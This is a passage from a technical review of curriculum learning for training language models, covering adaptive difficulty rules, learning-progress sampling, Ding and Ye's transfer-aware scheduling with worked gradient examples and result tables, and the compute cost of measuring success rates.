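At a difficulty of 40, an average reward of 0.6 raises the difficulty to 43, 0.3 leaves it unchanged, and −0.1 lowers it to 37. For about half the tasks, the algorithm picks several settings at random from the range up to the current level, so easier tasks remain in the mixture.

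The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, in percent, on a test of tool use over several turns:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.9 |
| Adaptive difficulty | 46.4 |
| Adaptive, without the random settings | 44.5 |
| Adaptive, smaller steps | 43.6 |
| Adaptive, larger steps | 38.8 |
| Always the highest difficulty | 41.5 |

Tang and colleagues compared their rule with constant maximum difficulty, which is a weak baseline, but not with a random mixture of difficulties. In their main runs, D reached its maximum about halfway through training, so the benefit could come from an easier start rather than from adapting to the learner. Changing the step size lowered performance by 2.8 to 7.6 points, which suggests that the rule is sensitive to this setting or that results vary a lot between repeated runs.

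When no program can check the answers, a developer can still adjust difficulty by rewriting individual prompts to suit the learner, as Kim and colleagues did with LLM-as-a-Tutor.

The target success rate can also adapt. In *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026), it settled at about 43% with groups of four attempts, 29% with groups of eight and 18% with groups of 16. At these rates, 86%, 94% and 96% of groups, respectively, would still be informative. Compared with several fixed targets, the adaptive target gave the best single-attempt accuracy and came within 0.2 points of the best result for solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts.

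### Learning progress

All these rules choose problems based on how well the learner is doing, but an older idea is to choose them based on how fast it is improving. Suppose a learner has been solving 50% of geometry problems for weeks, while its success rate on counting problems has just risen from 10% to 20%. A rule that aims for a 50% success rate would choose geometry, and one that follows learning progress would choose counting.

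"Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks" (2017), by Alex Graves and colleagues at DeepMind, used the network's learning progress to decide how often to sample each task. One measure of progress was how much the loss on an example fell after the network trained on it. A multi-armed bandit algorithm favoured the tasks with the greatest recent progress but still tried the others occasionally. In some experiments, this halved the time the network needed to reach a satisfactory level.

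Progress is difficult to measure with success rates. If a learner solves a problem a quarter of the time, the difference between two measurements of eight attempts each has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, even if the learner hasn't changed. Reducing that to 5 points would take 150 attempts per measurement. Graves and colleagues tracked progress on whole tasks, which pools many examples. This method works better for a few difficulty levels than for thousands of separate problems.

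### Transfer between levels

Fast progress at one difficulty level may barely improve performance at the others. Graves and colleagues addressed this with one of their measures, which tracked improvement on a final target task after training on something else. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (Ding and Ye, 2026) extends the idea to every pair of levels with a method called Transfer-aware Dynamic Curriculum Sampling.

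Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on level *i*, the list of numbers that shows how the loss responds to each weight. After a small training step on level *j* with learning rate η, the loss on level *i* changes by about −η gᵢ·gⱼ, where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A step on level *i* itself would change it by −η gᵢ·gᵢ. The ratio of the two is the Relative Transfer:

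Re(i, j) = (gᵢ·gⱼ) / (gᵢ·gᵢ).

A value of 1 means that practice on level *j* helps level *i* as much as practice on level *i* would. A negative value means practice on level *j* harms level *i*. For example, if the easy gradient is (1, 2) and the hard one is (3, 1), their dot product is 5. The easy gradient's dot product with itself is also 5, and the hard one's is 10. Hard practice therefore helps the easy level as much as easy practice would (5/5 = 1), while easy practice helps the hard level half as much as hard practice would (5/10 = 0.5).

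The schedule moves from easy to hard, but each level's share of the batch depends on these Relative Transfer values. The algorithm finds the levels for which the current level's Relative Transfer is below 0.5, meaning that practice on the current level helps them little. The lower the average of their values, the more of the batch they get together, and the levels helped least get the largest shares. Suppose two such levels, with values of 0.1 and 0.4, together get 40% of the batch. If the setting that controls the division is 5, the first gets 33% of the batch and the second 7%. When practice on a harder level would strongly help the current one, the algorithm also adds some of that harder material early.

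Ding and Ye tested this with supervised fine-tuning on Sudoku puzzles, artificial arithmetic problems (iGSM) and programming tasks (KodCode). The table shows the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, in percent:

| Schedule | Sudoku | iGSM | KodCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.4 | 35.3 | 60.7 |
| Easy to hard | 20.5 | 35.0 | 58.0 |
| Easy to hard, with half of each stage random | 19.0 | 39.0 | 58.2 |
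| Transfer-aware | 23.1 | 42.8 | 61.9 |

Practice on the hardest Sudoku puzzles greatly improved performance on easier ones, which may be why ordinary easy-to-hard training worked there. Transfer was much weaker in the other two tasks, so a model that stopped practicing the easier levels would forget them, as Zhu, Liu and colleagues found with their stories. This explanation is plausible but rests on three tasks.

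The gains over the best fixed schedule are also uncertain. The iGSM and KodCode tests had 200 problems each, so a score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, while the gains were 3.8 and 1.2 points. The method still beat the best fixed schedule with three other models on both Sudoku and iGSM, by 1.8 to 20.8 points. In the main tests, difficulty was based on the number of blank cells, the number of reasoning steps and the success rate of a GPT model. When Ding and Ye instead used the learner's own accuracy and trained it on its own answers, the gains were only 1.0 point on GSM8K and 0.5 points on programming.

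*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning on several domains. Its bandit algorithm favours domains that give the learner a strong training signal and whose gradient also points in a direction that suits the other domains.

### The cost of measuring success rates

Measuring success rates before training can take a lot of computation. At 16 attempts each, 50,000 problems require 800,000 attempts, or 8 billion tokens if the average attempt is 10,000 tokens long. Each step of Nano's training used 128 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 2,048 attempts. The measurement would therefore take as many attempts as 391 training steps, which is one full pass through the problems, without teaching the model anything.

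Agent tasks take longer still. In Zhang and colleagues' work, one attempt could take up to 150 steps and up to 90 minutes. They screened about 22,400 tasks with eight attempts each, or about 179,000 attempts. Training used 256 attempts per update, so the screening was equivalent to 700 updates in number of attempts.

Making 8 attempts per problem instead of 16 halves the computation, but it raises the standard error of the success rate from 12.5 to 17.7 percentage points for a problem the learner solves half the time. Another option is to measure success rates with a smaller or faster model, as NVIDIA did for LN-Ultra and Zhang and colleagues did for two of the three kinds of task they screened, though the rates then describe that model rather than the learner.

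Training attempts can also serve as measurements, at no extra cost. Maco-RL updates a task's weight after each new group of attempts, and Tang and colleagues' rule needs only the average reward of the last batch. *expo* (2026) keeps a running average for each problem:

new estimate = α × old estimate + (1 − α) × latest success rate.

If α is 0.8, a problem with an estimate of 30% moves to 39% after the learner solves it in six of eight attempts. Averaging reduces the effect of luck, but the estimate changes only when the problem comes up. The released collection of Nano's tasks has 93,244 entries, according to *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026). At 128 tasks per step, a typical task would come up once every 728 steps, long enough for its estimate to go out of date.

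Grouping problems into levels avoids most of this computation. Ding and Ye recalculate transfer every 25 steps using gradients from only eight examples per level, so they don't need repeated attempts. With four levels, that is 32 examples each time, though a gradient averaged over eight examples only roughly represents a whole level.
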